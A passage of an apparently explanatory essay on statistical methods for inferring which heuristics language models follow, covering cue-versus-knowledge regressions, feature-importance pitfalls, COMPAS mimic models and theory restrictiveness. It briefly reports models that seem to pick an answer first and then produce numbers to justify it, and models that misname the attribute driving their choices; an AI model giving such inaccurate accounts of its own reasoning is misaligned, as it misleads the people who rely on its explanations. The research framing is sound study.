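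The comparison is evidence against the answer-only model having used a sound method and made random mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model followed one of the heuristics among the features. The model wrote almost no working, so it may have made the same internal calculation on every run, repeating any flaw in it. A model that lost track on long lists and always answered too low would also make predictable mistakes. A researcher could test for this by predicting the mistakes from list length alone, then checking how much the other features improve the prediction.

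## Do surface cues predict the answers better than the model's own knowledge?

A high fit shows that the features predict a model's answers, but another explanation might predict them better. A stronger test is to compare how well both explanations predict the same answers. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, using questions such as which of two rivers is longer. For the smallest models, surface cues such as popularity predicted the choice better than the model's own estimates of the two lengths. For larger models, the estimates became more predictive. But the comparison favoured the cues, because the researchers fitted the cue model to the choices, while the prediction from the estimates had no parameters to fit.

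### The two predictors

Lehmann and colleagues asked about ten attributes: river length, building height, mountain height, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, the atomic number of elements, the heat of chilli peppers, and people's follower counts. For each, they took up to 1,000 of the most popular entities and paired each entity with one random partner from the lower half of the values and one from the upper half, so some comparisons were close and others easy.

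They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. They used 12 prompts for each pair, with three wordings that asked for the larger entity and three that asked for the smaller, each presenting the two entities in both orders. In separate prompts, they asked for each entity's value in three wordings and kept the estimate the model was most confident in.

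Ranking two entities by these estimates gave the right answer more often than asking the model to compare them. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B even had more accurate estimates than some much larger models, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their poor choices. However, the scoring slightly inflated the estimates' accuracy, because when a response contained several numbers, the program kept the one closest to the truth.

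Two predictors then competed to predict each choice:

- The cue model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It has two yes-or-no features: whether the first entity is more popular, judged by page views, and whether its name is more closely associated with words such as "longest" as opposed to "shortest". A constant term captures any preference for the first or second position. Lehmann and colleagues fitted it separately for each model, wording and attribute.
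- The rival is the rule "follow your own numbers". It predicts that the model will choose whichever entity its own estimates favour.

The cue model's average accuracy across the ten attributes was as follows. The paper shows the rival's accuracy only in charts.

| Language model | Choices the cue model predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 59% |
| OLMo2-1B | 60% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% |
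| OLMo2-7B | 70% |
| Llama3-8B | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% |
| Mistral-24B | 64% |
| OLMo2-32B | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% |

These figures alone are poor evidence of shortcuts, because the cues correlate with the correct answers. The more popular of two countries has the larger population 68% of the time. Light elements such as carbon are better known, so the more popular of two elements has the higher atomic number only 24% of the time. A regression fitted to a perfect solver's answers would therefore predict the less popular element and match those answers 76% of the time. On average, the better cue for each attribute would predict a perfect solver's choices about 62% of the time.

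The cue model predicted the three largest models only slightly better than it would have predicted a model that was always right. On chemical elements it did slightly worse, scoring 74% to 75% for them and 76% for a perfect solver. The two 1B models were less predictable than a perfect solver, probably because their choices were erratic. The cue model's accuracy also doesn't fall steadily with model size, so the shift towards the rival in larger models must come mostly from their choices agreeing more often with the estimates.

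### Where the predictors disagree

Lehmann and colleagues sorted every choice by which of the two predictions it matched. The numbers in this example are invented.

| The choice matches | Their interpretation | Choices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Own numbers only | The model compared numbers | 20 |
| Both | Either explanation is possible | 40 |
| Cues only | The model followed surface cues | 25 |
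| Neither | Noise or an unmeasured cue | 15 |

Here the cue model predicts 65 choices correctly and the rival predicts 60. Both predict the same 40 correctly, so the difference between them comes entirely from the 45 pairs where they disagree. In the smallest models, more choices matched only the cues than only the numbers, while the larger models showed the reverse.

Few choices matched neither prediction, and Lehmann and colleagues conclude that numbers, cues or both can explain most choices. This is weak evidence because the model has only two options. If the predictors agree on half of the pairs, a model choosing at random would match neither prediction on only 25% of pairs. Comparing the choices that match neither prediction with those that match both is more informative, since random choice would make the two equally common.

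Choices that matched the cues but not the model's own numbers were usually wrong, but this adds little evidence that the cues misled the model. The numbers were usually right, and when they are right, a choice between two options that contradicts them must be wrong.

When a surface cue and the model's knowledge predict the same choice, it is easy to miscount that choice as heuristic. Psychologists had this problem with the recognition heuristic, the rule that if you recognise only one of two cities, you judge it to be the larger. Hilbig (2010) shows in *Precise models deserve precise measures* that counting the choices that match this rule overstates how often people use it. Suppose someone relies on recognition alone for 60% of these pairs and otherwise uses knowledge that is right 75% of the time. If the recognised city is larger in 80% of the pairs, this person will choose it 86% of the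 time.

Hilbig recommends a measurement model that also uses the person's errors. In this example, the person chooses the recognised city in 90% of the pairs where it is larger and 70% of the pairs where it is smaller, a 20-point difference. Recognition alone would produce no difference, and knowledge alone would produce a 50-point difference (75% against 25%). The person must therefore have used knowledge on 40% of the pairs and recognition alone on 60%. In simulations under ideal conditions, the model's estimates differed from the true rate by .02 on average, compared with .30 for simple counting.

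To separate some of the choices that matched both predictions, Lehmann and colleagues swapped the two names in the prompt. If the cue model's prediction changed but the language model still chose the same entity, they concluded that it had relied on its numbers. This happened in about 30% of these cases for almost every model. Some smaller and mid-sized models, such as Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B, often switched their choice as the cue model predicted, which suggests that name order had decided the original answer. A choice that stays the same after the swap could still depend on popularity, though, because swapping the names doesn't change how popular each entity is.

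### The balanced subset

Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced, orthogonal subset of the answers to separate the cues from the model's knowledge and from each other. For each answer, they recorded whether the larger entity was more popular, whether it came first in the prompt, whether it was more strongly associated with words for large values, and whether the model's estimates ranked it higher. These four yes-or-no facts have 16 possible combinations. For each wording, they found the rarest combination and sampled the same number of answers from each of the others.

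In this subset, each cue favours the larger entity exactly half of the time, whatever the other cues do, so neither word association nor the accuracy of the model's numbers can explain an apparent effect of popularity. But the subset can exclude most of the data. For countries, it never held more than 288 of roughly 4,700 answers, and for several models it held 96, one per combination and wording.

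The effect of each cue is a risk ratio, the model's accuracy when the cue favours the right answer divided by its accuracy when it doesn't. If a model is right 60% of the time when the larger entity is the more popular one and 50% of the time otherwise, the risk ratio for popularity is 1.2. For order, Lehmann and colleagues report the ratio in whichever direction makes it greater than 1, because some models prefer the first position and others the second.

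| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Own estimates | About 1.5 for the largest models |

Order was the strongest of the three surface cues in every model, and in most small and mid-sized models it also mattered more than the model's own estimates.

Order may account for almost all of the cue model's success with Qwen3-1.7B. The smallest models were barely better than chance, so suppose half of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were correct. A risk ratio of 2 would then mean that it was right about 67% of the time when the correct answer was in its preferred position and 33% of the time otherwise, so it would have chosen that position about two thirds of the time. Always predicting that position would score about 67%, close to the full cue model's 69%.

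Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing risk ratios between models, because the same gain in accuracy gives a higher ratio when the starting accuracy is lower. A rise from 40% to 50% is a ratio of 1.25, while a rise from 80% to 90% is about 1.13. They found that the ratio for a model's own estimates grows with model size, but this is therefore only rough evidence that larger models use their estimates more.

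Balancing also can't remove the influence of unmeasured cues. Lehmann and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor could explain away the effects of popularity and association if it were only weakly related to both the cue and accuracy, with risk ratios of about 1.1 to 1.6. The order effect is more secure, since swapping two names changes nothing about the entities.

### When models use their numbers

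In the larger models, the model's two estimates tended to be further apart, closer to the truth, and more consistent across wordings when its choice matched only the numbers than when it matched only the cues. The difference in the distance between estimates was about 0.04 standard deviations for the 1B models and 0.79 for the 32B models. Lehmann and colleagues infer that larger models switch selectively between using their knowledge and using heuristics.

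A simpler process could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always compares two values, but the values it recalls vary slightly with the question. When the two values are close, the model will sometimes recall them in the opposite order from the estimates the researchers collected separately. The model's choice will then contradict those estimates, and the researchers will count it as following the cues if the cue model happened to predict it.

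One of the paper's examples shows this kind of variation. When asked for each height separately, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. When it wrote out its reasoning about which was lower, it gave heights of about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. That choice contradicts its separate estimates, even though the written reasoning compares two heights.

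Letting the three Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and raised the agreement between their choices and their estimates by nearly the same amount. The effects of all three surface cues became negligible in the 8B and 32B models, but order remained decisive in the 1.7B model. Agreement with the estimates was still well short of 100%. In some responses, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

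*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that answer questions about graphs (networks of linked points). Switching which of two candidate answers had more incoming links, while keeping the correct answer the same, strongly affected the accuracy of a model that answered directly. The switch barely affected a model that wrote out its reasoning, but that model was more vulnerable to the number of links at the next step along the path.

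### An uneven contest

The cue model has three fitted numbers for each of 60 combinations of wording and attribute, or 180 for each language model, while the rival has none. Scoring the cue model on held-out data keeps memorisation from raising its score, but it still has the advantage of being fitted to the particular language model.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) measures how much such adaptation can contribute. It tests theories of how people value lotteries, once with parameters fitted to the data and once with parameters drawn from earlier literature. A theory's completeness is the share of predictable variation it captures. Without fitting, expected utility theory kept 85% of its completeness, cumulative prospect theory kept 66%, and disappointment aversion kept only 3%. Fitting can therefore account for anything from a little to nearly all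 of a fitted account's success, even on held-out data.

The rule that predicts choices from the model's own numbers also can't represent a preference for one position, because it predicts the same entity in either order. If the model changes its choice when the names are swapped, the rule is right for only one of the two orders. If this happened on 40% of pairs, the rule's accuracy would be at most 80%, even if the model followed its numbers on all the others. The cue model can capture the preference with its constant term.

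Lehmann and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation but don't say whether they kept both orders of a pair in the same fold. This probably made little difference, because the cue model's two yes-or-no features give it only four possible inputs, too few to identify a particular pair. For cities, each fit also estimated only three parameters from about 3,000 answers. For peppers, each fit had only about 115 answers, so chance could matter more. A more flexible surrogate that received the estimates themselves could identify pairs, so both orders of a pair would need to be in the same fold.

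### A nested comparison

A fairer contest would fit both explanations in the same way and give both of them an order term. For questions that ask for the larger entity, the full regression could be

log-odds of choosing the first entity = constant + a × popularity + b × association + c × ln(first estimate / second estimate)

The constant captures the order bias. The last term is positive when the model's estimate for the first entity is larger, and it grows with the gap between the two estimates. Dropping terms gives smaller regressions nested inside the full one. The researcher fits each version on the same training pairs and scores it on the same held-out pairs. The results in this example are invented.

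| Predictors | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Follow your own numbers", not fitted | 63% |
| Order alone | 62% |
| Order and surface cues | 66% |
| Order and own estimates | 71% |
| Order, surface cues and own estimates | 72% |

In the original comparison, the cues would predict the choices with 66% accuracy and the estimates with 63%. In the fairer comparison, the cues stay at 66% but the estimates reach 71%. Adding the estimates to the cues improves accuracy by 6 points, while adding the cues to the estimates improves it by only 1. If neither addition helped much, the cues and the estimates would carry nearly the same information about the choices, and a regression couldn't separate them. A score based on predicted probabilities would be more sensitive than accuracy, because a new term can improve the probabilities without changing which entity the regression predicts.

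Noise in the estimates would still favour the cues. Popular rivers tend to be longer, so popularity is probably related to the length a model uses when it compares rivers. If the separately collected estimate measures that length imperfectly, popularity can improve the prediction even if the model never uses popularity itself. Averaging the estimates from several wordings would reduce this problem.

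*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses this kind of regression to learn which features drive a language model's comparisons. The probability that the first item wins depends on the difference between the two items' scores on a feature, plus a constant for position.

Researchers who score nested models on the same data used to fit them must account for the number of parameters. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that adding a free parameter always improves the fit and makes a model less restrictive. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) therefore compares rival models of how players choose in games using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise each extra parameter.

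### Rivals in other studies

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran a nested comparison on 41 open models. In each of 192 short passages, one person puts an object somewhere and another person moves it while the first is either present or absent. The model then completes a sentence about where the first person thinks the object is. The surface cues included which location the passage mentioned first and which last. The rival explanation was that the model tracks what the first person knows.

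For each model, Trott and colleagues fitted a regression with the surface cues and the person's knowledge, then removed only the knowledge term. Including that term significantly improved the fit for 14 of the 41 models, so the surface cues in the regression couldn't fully explain those models' answers. The result for the other 27 doesn't show that they relied on surface cues, because the passages came from only 12 scenarios, which may be too few to detect a weak effect.

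The regression can also be compared with the model's own explanation of its choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models to choose between two options with four attributes, such as the efficacy and safety of a drug, and to name the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression on the differences between the options correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. They showed every problem in both orders and split the data by problem, so both versions of a problem stayed in the same part of the split.

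A rule that gave the same attributes equal weight was 11% less accurate than the regression. Since both use the same information, the gap shows roughly how much fitting the weights helped. The model named the attribute that the regression ranked as most influential only 61% of the time. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the regression's top attribute from the prompt changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

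A rule with no fitted parameters can still predict a model's choices well. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models with a rule that always takes the gamble with the higher expected payoff. The choices of leading models trained to reason correlated .86 to 1 with the rule's across different presentations of the gambles, and the order of the options hardly affected them. The choices of leading conversational models correlated less than .5 with the rule's and depended strongly on order. The rule wasn't fitted to any model's choices, so flexibility can't explain its close match with the reasoning models. But the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and a different rule that favoured the same gambles would have matched just as well.

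## Can the fit show which features are followed, or that one is missing?

The fit can't show which features a model follows, because R² is one score for the whole list of features. Importance scores attribute the fit to individual features, but they describe how the forest uses them, not how the model does. They also become unreliable when features are closely related, as many of Alam and Rastogi's are. A fit well below the noise ceiling suggests that a feature may be missing, but doesn't show which one. A human-readable surrogate gives better evidence on both questions, especially if the researcher has first tested it on simulated solvers with known rules.

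Alam and Rastogi ranked their features by importance but didn't publish the ranking, so readers can't tell whether the forest relied mostly on record highs, beam search or the length of the list.

### How importance scores work

Impurity importance adds up how much each feature helped while the algorithm was growing the trees:

1. At every split, record how much the squared error fell.
2. Credit that amount to the feature used in the split.
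3. Add up each feature's credit over all splits and trees, then divide by the total so that the shares sum to 1.

In the earlier coin example, splitting at "amount ≤ 20" lowered the squared error from 26 to 1, so the amount would get a credit of 25.

Permutation importance measures how much worse the finished forest predicts when one feature stops being informative:

1. Predict the answers to held-out instances and record R².
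2. Shuffle one feature's values among those instances and leave every other feature in place.
3. Predict again with the same forest.
4. Take the fall in R² as the feature's importance, averaged over several shuffles.

Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, used permutation importance on forests with 46 features of short texts, such as the share of common nouns. The forests predicted a property of a model's internal representation of each text, rather than the model's answer. This property is roughly the number of independent directions in which similar representations vary. For a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, R² was .547. Shuffling the average length of a token (a word or piece of a word) lowered R² by .136, more than shuffling any other feature.

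Impurity importance favours features with many different values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007, *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*) simulated 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 simulations, the continuous feature and those with many categories had the highest average impurity importance, although all five should have scored the same. A continuous feature with 120 different values allows 119 splits, while a feature with two categories allows only one, so the continuous feature has many more chances to lower the error by luck.

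Alam and Rastogi's features differ in this way too. The mean has a different value for almost every list, while the number of record highs has only a few possible values, so the mean could rank higher than it should. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a corrected version of impurity importance that takes almost no extra time to compute.

Permutation importance averaged about zero for all five useless features in the simulation. However, it varied more between simulations for features with many categories, so a ranking from a single dataset could still be misleading.

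Repeated runs of the same list can also make a feature look important when it only identifies the list. Forest software often calculates permutation importance on out-of-bag cases, the ones left out of a tree's random sample. With 256 runs per list, each tree's sample will contain some runs of practically every training list, so the out-of-bag answers come from lists the tree was trained on. Impurity importance has the same weakness because it comes entirely from the training data. Calculating permutation importance on whole held-out lists avoids this.

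### Two names for the same count

Alam and Rastogi's features include both the greedy length and the number of record highs, which are always equal. Suppose a model counts record highs, and its answers to two lists are 2 and 4. A forest with only one of these features predicts both answers perfectly. A forest with both uses each in about half of its splits, because they predict equally well. Its prediction is then roughly the average of the two columns. With only two lists, shuffling a column either swaps its two values or changes nothing.

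| Features in the forest | Feature shuffled | Predictions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record highs only | Record highs | 4, 2 | 8 |
| Both | Record highs | 3, 3 | 2 |
| Both | Greedy length | 3, 3 | 2 |
| Both | Both, in the same way | 4, 2 | 8 |

Adding the duplicate cuts the importance of record highs from 8 to 2, although the model hasn't changed. The two scores add up to only 4, half the original score. A feature that the model uses much less, but that has no duplicate, could now rank above both. Removing one of the two and refitting the forest would be even more misleading, because the forest would use the other in its place and neither would seem to matter.

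A duplicate can also increase the pair's combined share of impurity importance. Alam and Rastogi's forest chose each split from about six randomly selected features out of roughly 40. At least one of a duplicated pair is available at about 28% of splits, compared with about 15% for a single feature, so the forest has more chances to use the duplicated count than any other feature.

Other features overlap as well. The share of distinct numbers and the share of repeated numbers always add up to 1, and the list's length determines 2√n. The two beam searches probably give the same answer on many lists. A shortlist that included both record highs and greedy length might look like evidence of two heuristics when there was only one. A researcher can avoid this by deleting exact duplicates before fitting, then shuffling or removing related features as a group.

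### Correlated features

A feature that the model ignores can appear important if it is correlated with one that the model uses. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, give the example of hospitals where complications after surgery are associated with higher death rates, but the association disappears once the severity of patients' illnesses is taken into account. A tree can easily miss this because it chooses its first split by considering one feature at a time, and complications alone predict deaths.

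They tested the effect on simulated data with twelve features. One feature had no influence on the outcome but had a correlation of .9 with two features that had a strong influence. When each tree's first split was selected from several candidate features, the feature with no influence was chosen more often than features that were as influential as those two but uncorrelated with any others. Later splits reduced this advantage but did not remove it.

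Shuffling also causes a separate distortion. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) traces it to combinations of values that never occur in the data. For example, shuffling pregnancy status independently of sex produces pregnant men. With lists of numbers, shuffling could combine a length of five with a count of nine record highs. The forest was not trained on anything like these cases, so its predictions for them are weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

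Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on a feature x₁ but not on x₂, which was strongly correlated with x₁. Where there was data, the random forest correctly predicted almost the same outcome whatever the value of x₂. But hardly any cases had both a low x₁ and a high x₂, so to predict the outcome for that combination, some trees used cases with a low x₁ and others used cases with a high x₂. Shuffling x₂ created many such combinations and changed the predictions, which made x₂ look important.

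One remedy is to refit the forest without the feature, and another is to shuffle its values only among instances that are similar in other respects. Both measure what a feature adds to the rest, so a low score may only mean that other features can substitute for it. When Domenichelli and colleagues shuffled token length, R² fell by .136. But when they removed it along with three other surface features and refit the forest, R² fell by only .020, because the remaining features could supply nearly all of the same information.

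Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, warn that SHAP has the same problem with impossible combinations. One of their alternatives predicts a feature from all the others and shuffles only the part the prediction misses. They first transform each feature's values to follow a bell curve, which keeps the new values within the range of the original data.

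*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* points out that extra credit for correlated features is a fault for some purposes but not others. In genetics, several correlated markers with high scores can help locate the gene responsible. Likewise, high scores for several related features could show that a language model's answers depend on something about rising order, but not whether the model counts record highs or looks for the longest rising run.

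### Surrogates that fit equally well

Importance scores also depend on which surrogate the researcher chose. Hooker and Mentch fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network to data from a known weighted sum of ten features. When the features were independent, all three methods ranked them in the same order. When two of the features were strongly correlated, the linear regression still ranked them correctly, but the forest and the neural network ranked those two above others with the same weight as theirs, and often above one with a larger weight.

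The linear regression had an advantage because the true rule was linear. With a real language model, nobody knows which form is right. Suppose a forest that uses only the beam-search features and another that uses only the patience-sorting tails both reach an R² of 0.84. The first would suggest that the model tracks a few promising subsequences, and the second that it uses something close to an exact method. With about 107 test lists, even a difference of 0.03 in R² could easily be chance.

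The Rashomon set is the set of models that predict almost equally well. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a proposal to calculate a feature's importance across this set instead of for one model. If record highs were important in every good surrogate, this would be much better evidence than a high rank in a single forest. A simpler check for Alam and Rastogi's data would be to fit a forest to each family of features alone and to each combination of families. This would show which families are indispensable and which can replace each other.

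### Regressing on several heuristics at once

With only a few features and a linear regression, a researcher can read the weights directly. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, did this for the probabilities that language models assign to words. They used three predictors:

- *Frequency*, the log of how often the word occurs in a large collection of text.
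- *5-gram probability*, the log of how likely the word is after the four words before it, judged by counts in the same text.
- *Similarity*, how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, as measured with word vectors.

They analysed 1,418 snapshots of models at different stages of training. These came from the Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters), several copies of GPT-2, and 18 small models they trained themselves. Six of the 18 were transformers, the design behind most language models, and the others used Mamba or RWKV, which are alternative designs. The regressions used about 78,000 words in sentences that didn't appear in any of the models' training data.

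At its peak, the regression explained 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probabilities, depending on the model. After the earliest steps of training (the first 128 for the smallest model and the first 32 for most others), it always explained at least half of the variance. The results were almost the same on words held out from the fitting, and they barely changed when Michaelov and colleagues counted word sequences in a different collection of text.

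The weights changed in a similar order in every model. Frequency and similarity gained weight first, while the weight of 5-gram probability stayed near zero or fell slightly below it. Then the weight of frequency fell as that of 5-gram probability rose, and finally the changes slowed. The fit was best when frequency had its greatest weight. Late in training, the fit fell most for the largest Pythia models, which were also starting to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues think these models were using more complex cues by then.

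A joint regression can separate effects that single correlations mix together. One similarity measure correlated .67 to .69 with word frequency, so it could have predicted the models' probabilities just by identifying common words. Another correlated only about .35 with frequency, and its correlation with the models' probabilities changed differently during training. Once the regression accounted for frequency and 5-gram probability, most of the difference between the two measures disappeared, and similarity still had a positive weight. Frequency also kept a positive weight, so the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would suggest.

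Log-probabilities also avoid the noise that makes Alam and Rastogi's comparison with the base model hard to interpret. A model always gives the same word in the same context the same probability, so the noise ceiling is 1 throughout training, and a fall in the fit must come from the relationship between the probabilities and the three predictors.

But a high fit doesn't show that the models follow crude rules. Common words really are more likely to come next, and so are words that often follow the previous four. An ideal predictor's probabilities would depend on these quantities too, and the study has no equivalent of the ground-truth fit to compare against. The extra weight on frequency is more informative, although even an ideal predictor might rely partly on frequency to correct a 5-gram count based on only a few examples.

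### Comparing a mimic with the real outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, put a ground-truth comparison at the centre of their method. They studied risk scores whose formulas were secret or hard to interpret. They had no way to submit new cases to the scoring systems, only records of people's features, their scores, and what happened to them later. From the same records and features, they fitted two models:

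- The *mimic* predicts the risk score.
- The *outcome model* predicts what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted.

Both models have the same readable form, a sum of separate curves:

prediction = constant + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each curve h shows how the prediction changes with one feature, and the researcher can add terms for pairs of features. Subtracting the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic's, for example, shows where the score varies with age differently than the real outcomes do. Two random forests would be hard to compare this way. Tan and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the differences, and rescaled two of the scores whose relationship with the outcomes wasn't linear.

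Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a rule they already knew. Other researchers had proposed a simple score to predict whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 if the officer saw or heard signs of criminal activity, and 1 if there was a bulge in the person's clothing. Tan and colleagues applied this score to 126,457 stops described by 40 features. The mimic recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features a weight of zero. This was an easy test, because the rule was a sum with no noise and the mimic was also a sum.

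A harder test used a Chicago police score that estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. The published data had 16 features, and the police said their model used eight of them. The mimic gave weight to those eight and essentially none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so the mimic's near-zero weights weren't simply due to those features being uninformative.

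### The COMPAS findings

Tan and colleagues then studied COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained records for fewer than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida.

| Feature | How the mimic of COMPAS compared with the outcome model |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | Nearly the same |
| Age | Similar from 20 to 70, different above 70. At 18 and 19, the mimic predicted low risk, while the outcome model's predictions were about the highest for any age |
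| Race | Higher risk for African Americans and lower risk for Caucasians than the outcomes supported |
| Gender | Higher risk for women and lower risk for men than the outcomes supported |

Some of these differences are based on few cases. Only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20, 0.5% were over 70, and 19% were women. Tan and colleagues also warn that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination against African Americans.

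The curve for race doesn't show that COMPAS uses race as an input, because the mimic could attribute to race the effect of a correlated feature that COMPAS uses but the data lacks. Tan and colleagues included race deliberately, because a score can treat groups differently without using race directly. A curve that isn't flat is weak evidence that the model uses a feature, but a flat curve is better evidence that it doesn't, provided that the mimic fits well and no other feature carries the same information.

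The COMPAS mimic didn't fit well. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a linear regression, a sum of curves, a sum with pairs of features, and a random forest all had about the same error. For Chicago, the sum of curves had a typical error of only 17 points on a scale of 0 to 500.

In the outcome model for Lending Club loans, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than in later years. The mimic showed much smaller effects. Nobody had been looking for this difference, which could mean that Lending Club updated its score slowly.

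### Testing for a missing feature

A missing feature could explain why no surrogate imitated COMPAS well. Tan and colleagues test for one by checking whether the mimic and the outcome model make errors on the same people. Suppose the score and the outcome depend on a measured feature x and an unmeasured feature z that is unrelated to x:

score = a·x + b·z

outcome = c·x + d·z + noise

Without z, the mimic's error is b·z and the outcome model's error is d·z plus the noise. The covariance of the two errors is b·d times the variance of z, so it differs from zero only if the score uses z and z also helps predict the outcome. C in the lens model equation is the same idea, although Tan and colleagues write the errors as distances, without a direction.

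The 95% confidence intervals for three measures of correlation were as follows.

| Score | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | .10 to .13 | .10 to .14 | .08 to .10 |
| Chicago police | .00 to .01 | .01 to .03 | .01 to .02 |

For Lending Club and the weapon score, none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero. Tan and colleagues conclude that the COMPAS data probably lack at least one important feature, but they find little sign of this in the other three datasets.

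A correlation of about .1 is small, but reoffending depends heavily on chance, which would weaken the correlation even if the missing feature were important. Tan and colleagues also checked whether they had too few cases. Adding 3,000 people with scores but no recorded outcomes lowered the mimic's error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. More data of the same kind would therefore have helped very little.

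A surrogate that is too simple can also produce correlated errors. If the score and the outcome both depend on a combination of age and gender that the surrogates can't represent, that combination acts like a missing z. This is less likely for COMPAS, because a random forest can represent such combinations and still did no better.

The test can't detect a feature that affects the model but is unrelated to the correct answer, because d is then zero. This is a serious limitation in a search for heuristics, since some of the worst ones depend on irrelevant cues, such as the parameter names that misled Gemma. The test also misses a feature if the measured ones can stand in for it, and a positive result doesn't identify what is missing. A researcher can check the test's sensitivity by deleting a feature that the model is known to use and rerunning the test.

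For the subsequence task, the test would compare the errors of two forests on held-out lists, one trained on the language model's answers and the other on the correct lengths. It would share the weaknesses of C. There would be little error to compare if the features almost determine the correct length, and the errors would also correlate if the language model used a correct method that goes beyond the features.

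Repeating the fit with fewer training lists would be more useful here. The answer-only model's fit was 0.741, and its noise ceiling was probably close to 1. If the fit rises steadily as the training set grows from 100 to 200 to 321 lists, the forest may just need more lists. If it levels off near 0.74, the features are probably incomplete, or the forest can't express the rule.

### Generating features automatically

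A person can only test the features they think of, so it would help if a program could suggest others. Recent work on this mostly describes features inside a language model (patterns in its internal activity) instead of producing input features for a surrogate. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-form descriptions of these internal features with descriptions in a structured language. The structured descriptions were as accurate as the free-form ones, but shorter and more consistent. In user studies, they helped people understand what the features responded to.

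*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses several AI agents. One extracts internal features and selects those that mark particular categories of text. Another proposes an explanation of a feature and generates test cases for it (24 by default).

These descriptions could become input features for the surrogate. If an internal feature responds to lists that start with a large number, a researcher could record whether each list starts with a large number and add that as an input. The previous section's study of comparisons between pairs of items is closer to the regression method, because its goal is to find readable features that predict a language model's choices.

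When a program proposes 1,000 features, some will fit the model's answers to 300 lists by chance. The program should therefore propose features using one set of lists, and the researcher should test them on another. Even when features pass this test, adding them can make a good fit less informative, because a larger collection of features can imitate more kinds of rule.

### Features that could fit almost anything

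*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* measures how many patterns a theory rules out by testing it on invented data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set some minimal conditions on the data, such as that people prefer more money to less.
2. Generate random sets of answers that meet the conditions.
3. Fit the theory to each set, and divide its error by the error of a simple baseline.
4. Average these ratios. The result is the theory's restrictiveness.

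A restrictiveness of 0 means the theory can fit every invented dataset perfectly, and 1 means it never does better than the baseline. The paper applied this measure to cumulative prospect theory, using 100 sets of invented prices for 25 lotteries.

| Parameters fitted | Completeness on real answers | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| All three | .95 | .29 |
| Two that describe how people weigh probabilities | .91 | .49 |
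| One that describes how people value money | .18 | .81 |

The full theory captured 95% of the predictable variation in people's real answers, but it captured an average of 71% in invented answers, so the 95% is less impressive than it looks. A version with one parameter removed was almost as accurate and ruled out many more patterns. The full theory has only three parameters, so having few parameters doesn't guarantee that a theory is restrictive.

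*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* points out that a theory's restrictiveness also depends on which parameter values it allows. A theory with every parameter fixed in advance, such as the rule "follow your own numbers" from the previous section, makes a single prediction and is as restrictive as possible.

A random forest would have a restrictiveness close to zero under the original definition, because it can tell the lists apart and reproduce almost any set of answers to them. Scoring it on held-out lists keeps memorized answers from counting, so its restrictiveness then depends on how many rules it could learn well enough to apply to new lists.

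To measure this, a researcher could write 100 arbitrary rules that each turn a list into a small number. One rule might count the numbers that are smaller than both neighbours, and another might give the length of the longest subsequence that rises by at least 50 at each step. The researcher would then fit a forest to each rule's answers, using the same features and grouped split as for the language model. If the baseline always predicts the mean, the ratio in step 3 is 1 − R², so the restrictiveness is 1 minus the average R².

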